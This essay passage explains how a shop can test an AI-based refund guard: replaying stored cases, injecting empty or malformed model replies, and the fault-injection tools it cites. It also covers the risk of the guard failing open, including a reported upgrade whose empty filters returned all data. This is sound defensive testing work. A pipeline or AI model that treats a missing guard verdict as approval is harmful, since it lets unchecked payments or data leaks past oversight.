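A backup model runs mostly when something else has failed, so its faults can stay hidden for months. The shop could replay stored refund cases through its backup guard with the production schema and parser. If 300 varied cases all produce a usable verdict, the true failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1%. Sending a few live requests to the backup each day would show whether it still works after an update.

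The same test is worth running before replacing the main model. The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports*, a second-hand summary of one team's experience, describes a model upgrade after which the filters for a data request ended up in the wrong field. This left the filter field empty, and in some cases the server returned data for all dates or all regions. The details are hard to confirm, but the mechanism is plausible because servers often treat an empty filter as a request for everything.

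To see what a pipeline does when the model fails, a team has to inject malformed outputs, because replaying cases shows only how often the model fails. This kind of testing is called chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems.

Several recent tools deliberately inject faults into agent systems. The one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a model's response or return a malformed one, and can limit the fault to a particular agent or phase. It marks the affected step in the trace, the record of what the program did, so that nobody mistakes the test for a real fault. AgentChaos, described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), alters the responses from a model's API. MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under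 Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), corrupts what tools return, including by breaking the schema. That paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", suggests that developers should not rely on a larger model to make up for missing checks.

MCP-Injector measures how faults affect an agent's performance. That can be the wrong measure for a guard, because treating a missing verdict as approval may help the agent finish more tasks, as it did in the timeout experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The shop's test should instead check whether the refund is paid. With a valid refund waiting, the test would replace the guard's reply with nothing, then `{}`, then `{"verdict": "al`, then a paragraph of prose. Each time, it would check that the payment system received no request and that the refund appeared in the staff queue as `no_verdict`. It should also send a proper "allow" and confirm that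 the refund goes through, because a pipeline that blocks every refund would pass all the other tests.

The test has to inject the fault where the model's reply normally arrives, so that the real parser, retry loop and fallback all run. It should use a copy of the payment system, or refunds to the shop's own account, in case the guard fails open.

Staff also need practice. In April 2026, Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 people used the emergency routes they would need to get into its systems if its own security tools stopped working. The shop could run a much smaller drill by switching the guard off for an hour on a quiet morning and checking whether staff can find the held refunds, decide on them and pay the ones that are due.
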